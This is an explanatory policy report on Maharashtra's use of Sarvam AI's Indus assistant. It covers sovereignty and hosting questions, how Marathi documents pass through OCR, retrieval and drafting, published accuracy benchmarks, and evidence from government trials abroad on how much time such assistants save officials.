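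Sarvam's models still rely on American technology, and an Indian company that owns its model can still depend on a foreign supplier for the next generation of chips. NVIDIA reports that Sarvam trained its models on more than 4,096 NVIDIA H100 chips and also used NVIDIA's networking equipment, training software and datasets. NVIDIA was advertising its products and had reason to stress its own part, but Sarvam's founder endorses the account on the same page.

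If the United States restricted chip exports, chips already in India would keep running, but Sarvam would have trouble training a larger model. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that would have capped sales of advanced AI chips to most countries, including India. The Trump administration dropped it that May, just before companies had to comply.

MAHA-AI may be less Indian than Fadnavis's phrase "indigenous AI model" implies. In June he described it as a system trained on the government's own data. But Dainik Hawk reports that users can choose between different models, which sounds more like a platform that finds relevant government documents and gives their text to existing models without retraining them. NIC has not published which models it installed, so they could be Indian, foreign or a mixture.

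#### Inspection and the off switch

Sarvam's promise that the state can inspect the systems could mean visiting the data centre, reading the records of who opened which file, examining the software, or testing the model. A site visit would confirm where the machines are but reveal little about whether an engineer had read a minister's draft. To check that, the state needs access records that the engineer couldn't edit.

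Inspecting the model is harder, because nobody can read its parameters to find out how it will answer a question about land records. Inspectors can check that the file in use is the one Sarvam declared by comparing the digital fingerprints of the two files. They can also ask the model test questions, including politically awkward ones, and repeat them after every update. Customers can test OpenAI's best models in the same way, but they can't do the fingerprint check because OpenAI doesn't give them the file.

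Any of the suppliers could also stop the service. In July 2025, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned Nayara. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services within days. A state government is a much less likely target than a refiner with Russian owners, but the case shows that foreign sanctions can lead a supplier to cut off a customer in India.

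Sarvam is less exposed to foreign sanctions policy, but it could run out of money, change its product or fall out with the state over the price. MAHA-AI is the safest option in this respect, but Maharashtra doesn't fully control it, because the people who maintain it work for NIC, a central government body. That dependence may matter more if rival parties ever govern the state and the centre.

The state could also combine the options by running Sarvam's model inside MAHA-AI. CIOL's *Sarvam AI Defends Foreign Model Hosting, Says Token Factory Uses Private GPU* (2026) notes that Sarvam has released the weights, or parameters, of its 105-billion-parameter model, so NIC could download it. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, the model takes up about 210 gigabytes. A single server with eight H100 chips, each with 80 gigabytes of memory, has about three times the space needed. The state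 would then have an Indian model on its own computers that Sarvam could not withdraw.

The state would still lack Sarvam's workspace, OCR and engineers, which are probably most of what it pays for. Sarvam charges ₹25 per million tokens of output from its updated model, so the ₹1,200 monthly licence fee would buy 48 million tokens, far more than an official could read in a month.

### The Token Factory dispute

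On 16 November, less than three weeks after the MahaINDUS launch, Sarvam opened Token Factory, a service that lets businesses and software developers use AI models without buying the computers to run them. Customers' programs send text to models on Sarvam's computers in India, and customers usually pay by the token. Barik reports in The Indian Express that the service offered Sarvam's own 105-billion-parameter model, Google's Gemma, and models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba. The foreign models are open-weight, so Sarvam can run them without sending anything to their makers. Sarvam was already processing more than 450 billion tokens a day on one DeepSeek model.

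People online were angry that Sarvam had trained its model with help from the publicly funded IndiaAI Mission and now seemed to be selling Chinese products. They were also disappointed. Nischal Jain, co-founder of Egma AI, wrote that people had thought of Sarvam as India's answer to the United States and China, and that its founding was "an emotional rally not just an economic one". He also sympathised with its need to earn money.

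Kumar answered the first complaint in detail on 22 November. According to CIOL, he said the mission had given about 20 startups a 40 percent discount on computing, with the subsidy going to the cloud companies rather than to Sarvam. He also said Sarvam used the discounted chips to train the model it released in February. Token Factory runs on chips that Sarvam obtained privately. Raghavan had already told Rai that private money paid for all of those chips and that the service used separate infrastructure.

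If that is accurate, Sarvam did not use subsidised chips to sell Chinese models. The mission also got the model it supported. Cheaper training does leave a company more of its investors' money for other things, but so does any subsidy to a firm with more than one product.

S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the central IT ministry, told reporters on 25 November that hosting open-weight models in India did not violate the India AI Mission's principles or misuse its incentives (Aryan, 2026, *Sarvam hosting China AI models doesn't violate India AI Mission*). He treated Sarvam's hosting business as separate from its work on a trillion-parameter model, which the government still supports. Krishnan was partly defending his own ministry's decision, since it chose Sarvam for the programme, but he was also the official best placed to know the terms of the support.

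The disappointment is harder to answer because it depends on what people thought Sarvam was for. Barik distinguishes owning the models from controlling the computers and data, whoever made the models. Token Factory meets the second standard, but it is hard to reconcile with Sarvam's own February definition of sovereignty and with the speech about digital colonies that Raghavan gave the day after the service opened.

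Another defence is commercial. Kumar said that selling tokens brings in revenue, which a company needs to train expensive models. Hemant Mohapatra, a partner at Lightspeed India, whose firm is one of Sarvam's largest investors, argued that other companies already make large sums hosting global models in India. Atharva Ingle of Jarvislabs, a competing Indian hosting company, wrote that its service matched or beat Sarvam's speed on three models at lower prices.

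Some of the security worries also come from confusing a model with a service. A downloaded Chinese model is a file, and it cannot send data to Beijing by itself. Leaks would have to come through the surrounding software or people with access. The model could still slant answers on some subjects or write insecure code, and Barik rightly notes that local hosting doesn't remove such risks. Hosts have to test for them whatever the model's country of origin.

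### Which model runs MahaINDUS

No public source appears to identify the model behind MahaINDUS. Sarvam AI's August announcement calls Indus a sovereign AI workspace, and Swarnim Pradesh's launch report credits Sarvam with helping to develop the platform, but neither names a model.

The public Indus app is the best clue to which model the state's version uses. When Sarvam released the app in February, it wrote that the app was "powered by our 105B sovereign model", as quoted by Northeast Herald. The state's version could plausibly use the same model or a successor. In November Sarvam released an update, Sarvam 105B-1711, which it says is better at reasoning and at using other software. But a workspace can use different models for different jobs, such as one for OCR and another for drafting, and its maker can replace any of them without changing what the user sees.

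Token Factory and MahaINDUS are separate products for different customers, and no source connects them, so Token Factory is not evidence that MahaINDUS uses Chinese models. The volume of DeepSeek traffic is not evidence either way, because the officials' use would be too small a share of it to notice. If each of the 2,500 officials used 100,000 tokens a day, which would be heavy use, the total would be 250 million, or about 0.06 percent of what Sarvam was already processing on that model.

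Krishnan said the government was using "some of these services" internally. He named no department, model or supplier, and he was speaking for the central government, so the remark doesn't identify what Maharashtra uses.

### The documents that would settle it

The most useful document is the agreement between the commissionerate and Sarvam, with its technical annexes. It should name the hosting company and site, list everyone who may open the state's data, including subcontractors, and define "inspect". The state could hold Sarvam to its promise if the agreement gave state auditors the access records on demand, but not if it offered only a yearly meeting.

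A one- or two-page list of the models in MahaINDUS, with version numbers and dates, would show where they came from. Sarvam would also have to be required to tell the state before changing any of them, or the list could be out of date within a couple of months.

The state can put such terms in a public order. For the police AI pilot, Maharashtra Home Department's *AI Powered Investigation platform सॉफ्टवेअर व इतर अनुषंगिक बाबींकरिता प्रशासकीय मान्यता देणेबाबत* (2026) gives the state the developer's "knowledge resource" as well as the rights to the software. In its technical approval, quoted in the order, the IT department asks for neutrality between vendors and suggests looking into hosting the platform in the state data centre. The order doesn't name a model, but it does make clear what the state will keep if the developer leaves.

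The equivalent for Indus is an exit plan, which should state the format in which officials get their notes and workspaces back, the date by which Sarvam must delete its copies, and how long the service must continue if the two sides disagree about money. The security audit report, or at least the auditor's name and the audit's scope, would show what "audited" covers.

MAHA-AI and MahaCrimeOS need the same scrutiny. NIC could publish its list of models and say who can log in to the servers, and the state could publish the Microsoft terms on data location and suspension of service. An RTI request might produce some of this, although the Act lets officials withhold commercial secrets. They may well claim that prices and security details qualify, but they would struggle to claim the same for the name of a model that anyone can download.

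## How Indus handles Marathi documents, and how accurate it is

When an official uses Indus to answer a citizen, several programs run in sequence, each working on the previous one's output. Sarvam and others have published accuracy figures for some of these programs, but apparently nobody has tested the whole sequence on government files.

### One RTI request, step by step

In this invented case, a woman who runs a hostel for schoolchildren in Satara district sends an RTI request in Marathi asking what monthly grant the state pays per child and which order sets the amount. A GR from 1994, which survives only as a scan, sets the grant at ₹190 and limits it to aided hostels. A GR from 2003 raises it to ₹450. A correct reply gives ₹450 and cites both orders.

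The official starts by uploading the scan, which OCR software turns into text. Sarvam AI's *Sarvam Vision* describes the company's own OCR, in which one module finds the blocks on the page, such as paragraphs and tables, another works out their reading order, and a model with 3 billion parameters transcribes them. The Marathi digits for 1 (१) and 9 (९) look alike, especially in a faint scan at 100 dots per inch, so ₹190 can come out as ₹110. This error is easier to miss than a misspelt word because ₹110 is as plausible a grant as ₹190.

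The software then has to make the text searchable. Most systems cut it into passages of a few hundred words and convert each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. A badly placed cut can leave the amount in one passage and the words "aided hostels only" in the next. The OCR mistake also stays in the text, so a search for ₹190 misses this order.

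The system also converts the question into an embedding and picks the passages whose embeddings are closest to it. The 1994 GR ranks high because it is full of words about hostels and grants. The 2003 amendment may be only two lines that replace one figure with another in paragraph 4 of an earlier order, identified only by number. It hardly mentions hostels, so the search can easily miss it. A system that follows reference numbers would find it, unless the OCR has also misread a digit in the number. GR Expert is meant to catch such amendments.

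The language model receives the question and the passages and drafts a reply in fluent Marathi, giving the grant as ₹110 under the 1994 GR. Both mistakes occurred before the model began drafting. If the official asks for the latest order on the subject and the passages don't include it, the model may add another mistake by inventing an order, with a number and date.

A senior officer may want the reply in English. The Marathi word for grant-aided is *anudanit* and for unaided is *vinaanudanit*, so a translation that drops the prefix *vina* reverses who qualifies. If the officer corrects the English and the system translates it back, the Marathi can also change in places the officer did not edit.

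Last, the official checks the draft. If the screen shows the OCR text beside it, both give ₹110, so the official has to open the image of the page to catch the mistake. The missed amendment is harder to catch, because nothing in the 1994 GR shows that a later one exists. An official who has handled hostel grants for years would know the figure was out of date, but a new official probably wouldn't. The applicant would then receive a figure less than a quarter of the right one.

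Sarvam has documented only parts of this sequence for Indus. The table separates what the company has published from what is usual in such systems.

| Step | Typical error | What is public about Indus |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the scan | A 9 becomes a 1 | Sarvam lists OCR as a function and describes its OCR model separately |
| Splitting and indexing | A condition loses its amount | Nothing; the account above is usual practice |
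| Finding passages | The search misses an amendment | Sarvam lists research into past policies, without a method |
| Drafting | The model invents a citation | Sarvam names its 105B model for the public Indus |
| Translating | "Unaided" becomes "aided" | Sarvam lists translation, without naming a model |
| Checking | The official compares the draft with faulty text | Nothing on whether the scan appears beside the draft |

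Indus may handle the search step better than the usual system. In posts quoted by the news site ETV Bharat (2026), Sarvam says that with its November model, Indus can handle tasks that need tens of tool calls in one turn. A tool call is a request from the model to another program, such as a search engine. A model that can search repeatedly could find the 1994 GR, look for later orders that cite its number, and so find the amendment. Sarvam also says the model checks its work more often on harder problems, but has published no figures on whether it does this with Marathi resolutions.

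### Inside Sarvam 105B

Sarvam AI says in *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* that the public version of Indus runs on the 105B model, though the state's version may not. Sarvam trained that model on 12 trillion tokens of code, web pages, mathematics, specialised texts and multilingual material, and devoted a substantial share of the training to the ten most widely spoken Indian languages.

Sarvam 105B is a mixture-of-experts model. A language model processes text in layers. Each layer first lets each token draw on the tokens before it, which is called attention, and then puts each token separately through a further network. A mixture-of-experts model replaces that network with many smaller ones, called experts. A router scores each expert for the token and sends the token only to those with the highest scores. Sarvam 105B sends each token to 8 of 128 experts, plus one that handles every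 token, according to Vultr's *Sarvam 105b*.

The model therefore uses about 10.3 billion of its 105 billion parameters for any one token. This takes close to the same amount of calculation as a 10-billion-parameter model, which keeps running costs low. The computer still needs to keep all 105 billion in memory, since the next token may go to different experts. The term "expert" is a little misleading, because there is unlikely to be one for Marathi and another for pension rules. Training determines which experts handle which tokens, and the division rarely matches subjects a person would recognise.

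Memory has become less of an obstacle since November. Kanchwala reports in *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model* that Sarvam has released a compressed 65-gigabyte version, which fits on a single graphics card with 96 gigabytes of memory. NIC could therefore try the model inside MAHA-AI with one card. The compressed version uses about 5 bits per parameter instead of the usual 16, which can reduce accuracy somewhat, so it would need to be tested separately from the full model.

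#### How much text fits

The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once, including the question, any documents and the answer. Sarvam AI's current documentation, *Sarvam-105B*, gives it as about 128,000 tokens. *印度 Sarvam AI 發表升級版開源模型 單張顯卡即可運行* (葉, 2026) gives 160,000 for the November version. At two tokens per word, 128,000 tokens is about 64,000 words. Both hostel orders would fit many times over, so an official who already knew about the amendment could upload the two files and skip the search. The search step is needed because the state's whole collection of resolutions would not fit.

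The number of words that fit in a given number of tokens depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Developers usually build one by starting from single characters or bytes and repeatedly joining the pairs that occur most often in a large sample of text. If the sample is mostly English, common English words become single tokens, while Marathi words are often split into several. The standard text encoding adds to the problem because it uses three bytes for each Devanagari character and one for each unaccented Latin letter. "Maharashtra" takes 11 bytes in Latin letters and 30 in Devanagari. Marathi also attaches endings such as "of" and "by" to the noun, so each noun has many forms and each form is rarer.

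A tokenizer that needs four tokens per Marathi word would cut the 64,000 words to 32,000. It would also double the cost per page for a customer who pays by the token, and roughly double the time to write a reply. CIOL's *Sarvam Launches Open-Weight AI Models Built For Multilingual India* explains that Sarvam built its own tokenizer for 22 Indian languages in 12 scripts. Sarvam reports that this tokenizer uses fewer tokens per word than those of other open models. This is an advantage for a Marathi office, though it affects cost and speed more directly than accuracy.

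### How good the language model is

Sarvam's main evidence on Indian languages is a test it designed for the February models. The company wrote 110 questions in English, 50 for general chat and 20 each for science and engineering, mathematics, and coding. It translated them into 22 languages, in the native script and in Latin letters. Google's Gemini 3 compared pairs of answers from different models for fluency, correct use of language and script, usefulness, and length. Sarvam 105B won 90 percent of the comparisons on average, and 84 percent in science, mathematics, and coding.

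The 90 percent win rate is good evidence that the model writes Indian languages well compared with the models it faced, but weaker evidence about official work. A win shows that one answer was better than another, and both could contain a wrong date. Only one of the four scores, usefulness, covers factual correctness, so a more fluent answer has an advantage on the other three. The questions were general, and the win rate is an average across all the languages, so the result for Marathi could be better or worse.

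Sarvam AI reports results on standard English tests close to those of other open models of similar size. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Sarvam 105B scored 90.6 percent and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B scored 90.0. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set of specialist questions, Sarvam 105B scored 11.2 percent, compared with 14.3 for OpenAI's o4-mini and 9.6 for Claude Sonnet 4. Those last two models date from 2025, and their makers have replaced them several times since.

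An outside test was less favourable. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (April 2026) gave Sarvam 105B a score of 18 on an index that combines several tests, well above the 8 of Sarvam's 2025 model, Sarvam-M. Other open models of around 100 billion parameters scored higher, with GLM-4.5-Air at 23, Mistral Small 4 at 27 and GPT-OSS-120B at 33. GPT-OSS-120B did better even though it uses only about 5 billion parameters per token, roughly half as many as Sarvam 105B. Sarvam 105B did relatively well on tasks that take several steps, where it beat GLM-4.5-Air.

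Sarvam 105B scored −60 on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge with scores from −100 to 100. This is the Artificial Analysis result most relevant to the invented citation. A right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and declining to answer scores zero. The model therefore gave 60 more wrong answers than right ones per 100 questions, so it got at most 20 right and at least 60 wrong. Artificial Analysis attributes the low score to the model's habit of answering when it should have abstained.

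The test measures recall from memory, but Indus can look things up, so an official with the right GR on screen will see far fewer errors than in the test. The risk is greatest when a search finds nothing, because a model that rarely declines to answer is then likely to make up an answer, which in the hostel case would be a nonexistent order.

#### The November update

Sarvam already uses Sarvam-105B-1711, the update it released on 22 November, in Indus. 葉 reports that the average score over eight tests of conversational agents rose from 42.6 for the February model to 73.9 for the update, and the score on a set of Indian-language tests rose from 30.1 to 79.1. The February model won 90 percent of its comparisons but scored only 30.1 on the Indian-language tests, so the result depends heavily on what is tested.

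Kanchwala compares the new model with competitors, using figures posted by a user of X. It scored 73.9, practically the same as Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (74.0) and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna (66.3). It costs about $0.15 per million tokens, against $0.85 for the Google model. Sarvam places it in the same "Flash-Lite" class of small, fast and cheap models. These are good results for a company of Sarvam's size, but the competing models come from the cheaper end of Google's and OpenAI's ranges, so the state would still get a more capable model by paying for a flagship.

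The difference may not matter much for routine letters, since models of this class can easily draft a polite Marathi reply from a correct passage. Working out which of six overlapping resolutions is in force is harder, and a stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes there. The update may also have made the model guess less often, but Artificial Analysis tested it before the update, and no new AA-Omniscience score appears to be public. Sarvam acknowledges in its notes on the model, as 葉 describes them, that the results do not come from audits in government offices.

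### How well Sarvam reads Marathi pages

OCR is the step with the best evidence for Marathi. Researchers usually report word accuracy, which is 100 percent minus the word error rate. The error rate is the number of words the software changed, dropped or added, divided by the number of words in the correct text. Software that adds a lot of invented text can therefore score below zero, as GPT-5.2 did on Sanskrit in Sarvam's test.

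Sarvam's test has 20,267 samples in 22 languages, each a block of text cut from a scanned page. The documents date from 1800 to the present, and the scans vary in quality. On the Marathi samples, Sarvam Vision got 93.1 percent of words right, compared with 90.4 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, 81.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 63.8 percent for GPT-5.2.

*IndicOCR* (Bodhan AI and AI4Bharat, 2026) later compared the two organizations' own OCR system with Sarvam Vision, a newer Gemini and several others, testing print and handwriting separately. As competitors, they had a reason to make Sarvam look bad, but their table puts Sarvam slightly ahead of their own system on printed text across all languages, which makes their other results more believable.

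| Marathi words read correctly (%) | Sarvam Vision | Gemini | IndicOCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam AI's test | 93.1 | 90.4 (Gemini 3 Pro) | not tested |
| IndicOCR's test, printed | 93.9 | 94.5 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 93.5 |
| IndicOCR's test, handwritten | 61.8 | 79.0 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 70.2 |

Sarvam and Google are about level on printed Marathi, but Gemini is far ahead on handwriting. GRs are normally typed or printed, but old files are full of handwritten notings, which officials need to find the reason behind a decision.

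An accuracy of 93.9 percent means about 18 wrong words on a page of 300. Many will be harmless, because a word missing only a dot above a letter counts as an error, just as a wrong amount does. But the answer to an RTI request might depend on five words or numbers, such as an amount, a date, a reference number, a place and the word "not". If errors fell at random, the chance of getting all five right would be 0.939⁵, or about 73 percent. For handwriting, it would be about 9 percent with Sarvam Vision and 31 percent with Gemini. Real errors cluster on bad pages, so the chance will be higher on a clean page and lower on a faded one.

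Old scans are difficult for all OCR systems. On a test that checks whether specific pieces of text appear correctly in the output, Sarvam Vision passed 49.8 percent of the checks on old scans. IndicOCR lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 47 percent and Chandra OCR 2, the best system, at 51 percent. These pages were in English, which OCR systems generally read better than Marathi. The Better India notes that faded ink, stamps, signatures and several scripts on one page make the job harder. The Mantralaya's files have plenty of each. No separate accuracy figure has been published for Marathi scans at 100 dots per inch.

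Sarvam AI's *Akshar*, the page for a product that digitises records for governments and other customers, advertises 84.3 percent accuracy "on Indian documents". IndicOCR's table lists the same figure as Sarvam Vision's overall score on the English portion of that test. A buyer could reasonably think the advertised figure refers to Marathi or Hindi files.

These results appear to be for the first version of Sarvam Vision. According to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala, Sarvam trained Vision 2.1 specifically on forms, irregular scans and regional handwriting. It scored 87.39 percent on a new Indian-language test of 6,909 samples and raised the overall English score from 84.3 to 87.3. The new Indian-language score is lower than the old Marathi one, but it covers all the languages and a different set of pages, so it doesn't show that the software got worse. In late November, Sarvam co-founder Pratyush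 Kumar promised more vision and speech models within two weeks, according to CIOL, so these figures may soon be out of date.

Sarvam AI limits OCR jobs to 10 pages per PDF, according to its developer documentation, so a 60-page file must be split into six parts. Indus may do this automatically. If it doesn't, a table that runs from page 10 to page 11 could lose its column headings.

Another approach is to have the software flag what it can't read. BharatGen, which already has an agreement with Maharashtra, announced Patram 1.5 on 26 November. Faisal (2026) reports in *BharatGen's Patram 1.5 Is a 7B AI That Reads India's Documents* that it flags unclear fields instead of guessing. In the hostel case, a flag next to the blurred digit would prompt the official to check the scan. That would be more useful than another percentage point of accuracy, provided the software flags the right places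 and not too many others.

### Translation, speech and the "22 languages"

Maharashtra's announcement of 22 languages refers to those listed in the Indian constitution. Whether Indus works in all of them depends on the function.

| Function | Sarvam model | Languages, besides English |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting and chat | Sarvam 105B | 10 in the documentation; 22 claimed at launch |
| OCR of print | Sarvam Vision | 22 |
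| OCR of handwriting | Sarvam Vision 2.1 | 11 |
| Translation | Sarvam-Translate | 22 |
| Speech to text | Saaras v3 | 22 at release |
| Text to speech | Bulbul v3 | 10 at release |

The discrepancy about drafting matters most. Business Standard's *AI startup Sarvam launches two made-in-India large language models* reported the February claim that the models support all 22 languages, while Sarvam's current documentation lists the ten most widely spoken. Both can be true, since Sarvam tested the model in all 22 and it can evidently write something in each. But the company concentrated its training on ten. Marathi is among them, since it has the third-largest number of native speakers in India. An official answering a letter in Konkani or Sindhi, both also spoken in Maharashtra, should expect a weaker draft than in Marathi.

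Sarvam has a separate translation model, Sarvam-Translate, which covers the 22 languages. Sarvam built it on the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, Google's open-weight model, according to Google DeepMind's *Sarvam AI built a translation model with Gemma 3*. Sarvam chose Gemma because it needed fewer tokens for Indian languages than other open models did. Indus may use Sarvam-Translate or translate with Sarvam 105B. No Marathi translation score for Indus appears to be public, which is a significant gap for an office that works between Marathi and English. Average scores would also miss the worst errors, because a translation that drops one prefix in a 40-word sentence still matches the correct version almost perfectly.

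The speech figures are harder to apply to Marathi. The AI Track's *Indian AI Startup Sarvam Debuts 105B Sovereign Model and Indus Beta* gives a word error rate of about 19.3 percent for Sarvam's speech recognition across ten languages. That is nearly four wrong words in a 20-word sentence, though some will be spelling variants that don't change the meaning. Sarvam's newer dictation product was tested on 2,959 recordings, all in English, and users had to correct 5.0 percent of characters, compared with 8.1 percent for Google's Gemini 3.5 Transcribe. For the tuberculosis calls and the speech trial in MAHA-AI, the state would need results for Marathi speakers on ordinary telephones, including people from Vidarbha and the Konkan coast, whose speech differs from the standard Marathi of Pune.

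Foreign models also cover Marathi. Business Standard reports that Anthropic has added ten Indian languages to Claude, including Marathi. The case for Sarvam on language therefore depends on it handling Marathi better or more cheaply. There is good evidence that it is cheaper, but the evidence that it is better is mixed for printed pages, negative for handwriting and missing for government drafting.

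### A test on the state's own files

Maharashtra could answer most of these questions in a few weeks by running its resolutions through MahaINDUS, MAHA-AI and a leading foreign model. The resolutions are already public, so the test wouldn't expose anything confidential.

To test OCR, the state could draw 300 scanned pages at random from several departments and decades, including typed, printed and handwritten ones. Two clerks would transcribe each page separately and then resolve any differences. The testers would report word accuracy and a stricter figure for amounts, dates, reference numbers, names and negatives, where an error can change an answer. Rescanning some of the surviving originals at 300 dots per inch would show how many of the errors come from the low resolution set in the manual, which the state can fix whatever software it buys.

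To test the replies, experienced officials could write 300 questions modelled on past RTI requests and agree on the answers beforehand. A third might depend on a later amendment, and another 30 or so should have no answer in the files, to check whether the assistant's reply states this. Officials who don't know which system wrote which draft would check whether each cited GR exists, is still in force and supports the sentence. The testers should run every question twice, once with the scans and once with the clerks' clean text. If the mistakes disappear with clean text, the state needs better OCR; otherwise the problem is in the search or the drafting.

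Three hundred questions are enough to find large differences. If a system gets 10 percent of them wrong, its true error rate is probably between about 7 and 14 percent. Measuring rare errors takes more questions, because a system that invents no citations in 300 replies could still invent one in every 100 replies. The state would also have to repeat the test whenever Sarvam changes the model, which it did less than four weeks after the launch.

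## Whether an AI assistant saves officials time

When Maharashtra approved Indus, Sarvam AI promised that routine paperwork would get faster "from day one". Neither the company nor the state appears to have published a target for time saved, a measurement of how long the work took before Indus, or a plan to evaluate the results. Chief minister Devendra Fadnavis said at the October launch that AI and linked databases would make government more efficient, but Swarnim Pradesh's report of his remarks includes no figure. No Indian government office appears to have published a controlled trial of a similar assistant, so the best evidence comes from abroad.

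### What officials say they save

Over 20,000 British civil servants used Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook and other Microsoft programs, in a three-month trial. The UK government announced the result in 2025 in *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks*. The saving of nearly two weeks is per person per year, and is based on users' own estimate that Copilot saved them 26 minutes a day. The government did not compare these users with staff who lacked Copilot.

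Other results from that year varied widely. State employees in Pennsylvania estimated that ChatGPT saved them 95 minutes on each day they used it, while staff at the Australian Treasury used Copilot less than they had expected to. Britain's Department for Business and Trade gave out 1,000 Copilot licences for three months, partly to learn which groups of staff would benefit most (Thomas and Woolgar, *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report*, 2025). Users saved the most time on written work, but some other tasks took longer with Copilot. The evaluators found no evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive (Civil Service World, *Copilot*, 2025), but they had no comparison group and could easily have missed a small gain.

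AI models have improved much since those trials, but the savings that officials report have not obviously grown. In August and September 2026, Japan's Digital Agency surveyed officials about Gennai, an assistant it built for about 180,000 civil servants. UA.News' *In Japan, AI saved civil servants 110 minutes of work per week* reports the average from 6,439 responses, which is 22 minutes per working day and close to the British figure. More than a third of the respondents said their working time had barely changed, and 31.2 percent rarely or never used Gennai. The two countries' results come from different people using different tools, so they don't show that better models make no difference, but the Japanese results suggest that a better model won't help much if nearly a third of staff rarely or never use it.

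A survey of the whole British civil service suggests smaller time savings than the Copilot trial. Dunton (2026), in *People Survey 2025*, reports that the government asked all staff about AI for the first time in autumn 2025. Government Transformation's *Quarter of civil servants say AI saves them at least an hour* reports that 27 percent said AI saved them an hour or more a week, and an hour a week is only 12 minutes per working day. Many respondents had no special licence or training, so Maharashtra's 2,500 officials could save more time, but they may not save as much as volunteers in a trial.

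France's government, which also wanted a sovereign assistant, tested L'Assistant for ten months with 10,000 officials in six ministries. Contrepoints' *L'État a choisi une IA répondant mal aux besoins des agents* reports that three quarters found it useful, but 57 percent said other generative AI tools met their needs better. The article is an opinion piece by a critic of the project, though its figures come from an independent evaluation. If Maharashtra's officials feel the same way about Indus, some will keep using ChatGPT and leave their Indus licences unused.

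### Why the reported minutes may be too high

Officials who report how many minutes a tool saved have to guess how long the task would have taken without it. They can easily remember the letter that took two minutes and forget the twenty minutes they spent correcting another. Those who want to keep their licence also have a reason to overstate the savings. Volunteers are likely to have work that suits the tool, and without a comparison group, evaluators can't tell whether officials saved time because of the tool or because the month was quiet.

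*An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), from Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, compares survey answers from 1,716 Copilot users with those of 2,535 non-users selected to match the users' grades and business areas. The trial covered head-office staff and ran from October 2024 to March 2025. From this comparison, the department estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day. When it asked users directly how much time they saved, 30 percent said more than an hour and 33 percent said between 30 minutes and an hour, which implies an average of at least 28 minutes.

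The 19-minute estimate depends on a questionable adjustment for people's interest in AI. Without it, the estimate was only 10 to 12 minutes. The analysts argue that people who are keen on AI tend to spend longer on these tasks anyway, so a simple comparison hides part of the saving. That is possible, but the department measured interest after people had started using Copilot, which may have changed their interest, as the department acknowledges in its report.

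It is also unclear how to convert the figure into a daily total. The 19 minutes is the average of eight separate estimates, which range from 9 minutes for meeting notes to 26 for searching. Together they add up to more than two and a half hours, far more than most users said they saved. Only 48 percent of licence holders answered the survey, and if the rest saved nothing, the average would fall to about 9 minutes.

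The department replies that its comparison gives lower figures than the users' own estimates, and that its controls removed some of the bias. Civil Service World's *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official* reports a similar defence from the evaluators of a separate British trial of coding assistants. They said users might have been too optimistic about the 56 minutes a day they reported saving, but thought the findings still strongly suggested that the tools were valuable. This is a fair defence of the claim that the tools save some time. When 90 percent of users report a saving, as at the Department for Work and Pensions, bias probably doesn't account for all of it. But it could easily account for half, which matters when a government is deciding what to pay.

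Officials may also have been using AI before their employer bought any. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,362 public workers in Europe, the United States and South Africa in March 2025. In the EU countries, 65 percent used generative AI, but only 19 percent said their organisation had adopted AI. Respondents came from a paid survey website, so the sample probably over-represents keen users of technology. If many Mantralaya officials already paste drafts into a public chatbot, Indus will save them less time than it would save officials new to AI. The state might still gain from moving confidential text to an approved system.

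### Trials that measured the work itself

The most relevant experiment took place in Pakistan, whose courts, like India's, inherited a colonial legal system. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) worked with the judiciary to build JudgeGPT, an assistant that looks up Pakistani law and judgments. They randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups. One got JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, another got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third got only the general course.

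The researchers also checked court records instead of relying on the judges' impressions. In a district where about 20 percent of judges had the tool and the specific training, courts resolved about 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3 percent. The appeal rate did not rise, so there was no sign that judges were rushing.

Random assignment avoids the bias that comes from studying volunteers, but the size of the gain is hard to believe. If a fifth of the judges produced the whole 6.3 percent gain, they each resolved roughly 30 percent more cases on average. Yet they sent JudgeGPT only about 212 prompts each over some 40 weeks, or about five a week. The court records also cover whole districts and extend only one year past the start of training. The trial is good evidence that an assistant can help a court finish more cases, but Maharashtra shouldn't plan on a gain of that size.

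The finding on training is more reliable because it comes from the system's logs. Judges with the specific training logged in about 56 times, compared with 10 for judges who had the same tool but only the general course. The judges with specific training also used the tool more to improve and summarise text, and less for open-ended legal questions, where a wrong answer is harder to catch.

Gomes (2026), in *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, also credits training for faster processing in two Brasília government offices. Staff took a 20-hour course and used free versions of commercial chatbots. Average processing time fell by 18 percent in one office and 50 percent in the other, according to the government's electronic file system, which does much the same job as eOffice. Gomes designed the method, taught the course and managed both offices, and neither office had a comparison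 group. The first office had also spent part of the year before the course dealing with an emergency batch of overdue cases. The percentages are therefore weak evidence that AI saves time, but the study does show that a government can measure processing times from records it already keeps.

The time saved also depends on the task. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of an assistant for court staff who check whether a claimant, such as a creditor, may win because the defendant never responded. The assistant gave a recommendation on each legal requirement and quoted the case papers so that the reviewer could check it. On requirements that took a lot of searching, it cut review time by up to 34 percent and errors by up to 62 percent. Finding a precedent in a thick Mantralaya file is similar work, so Indus might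 save time there too if it can read the file and shows the official where each statement came from.

### Why a faster draft may not bring a faster decision

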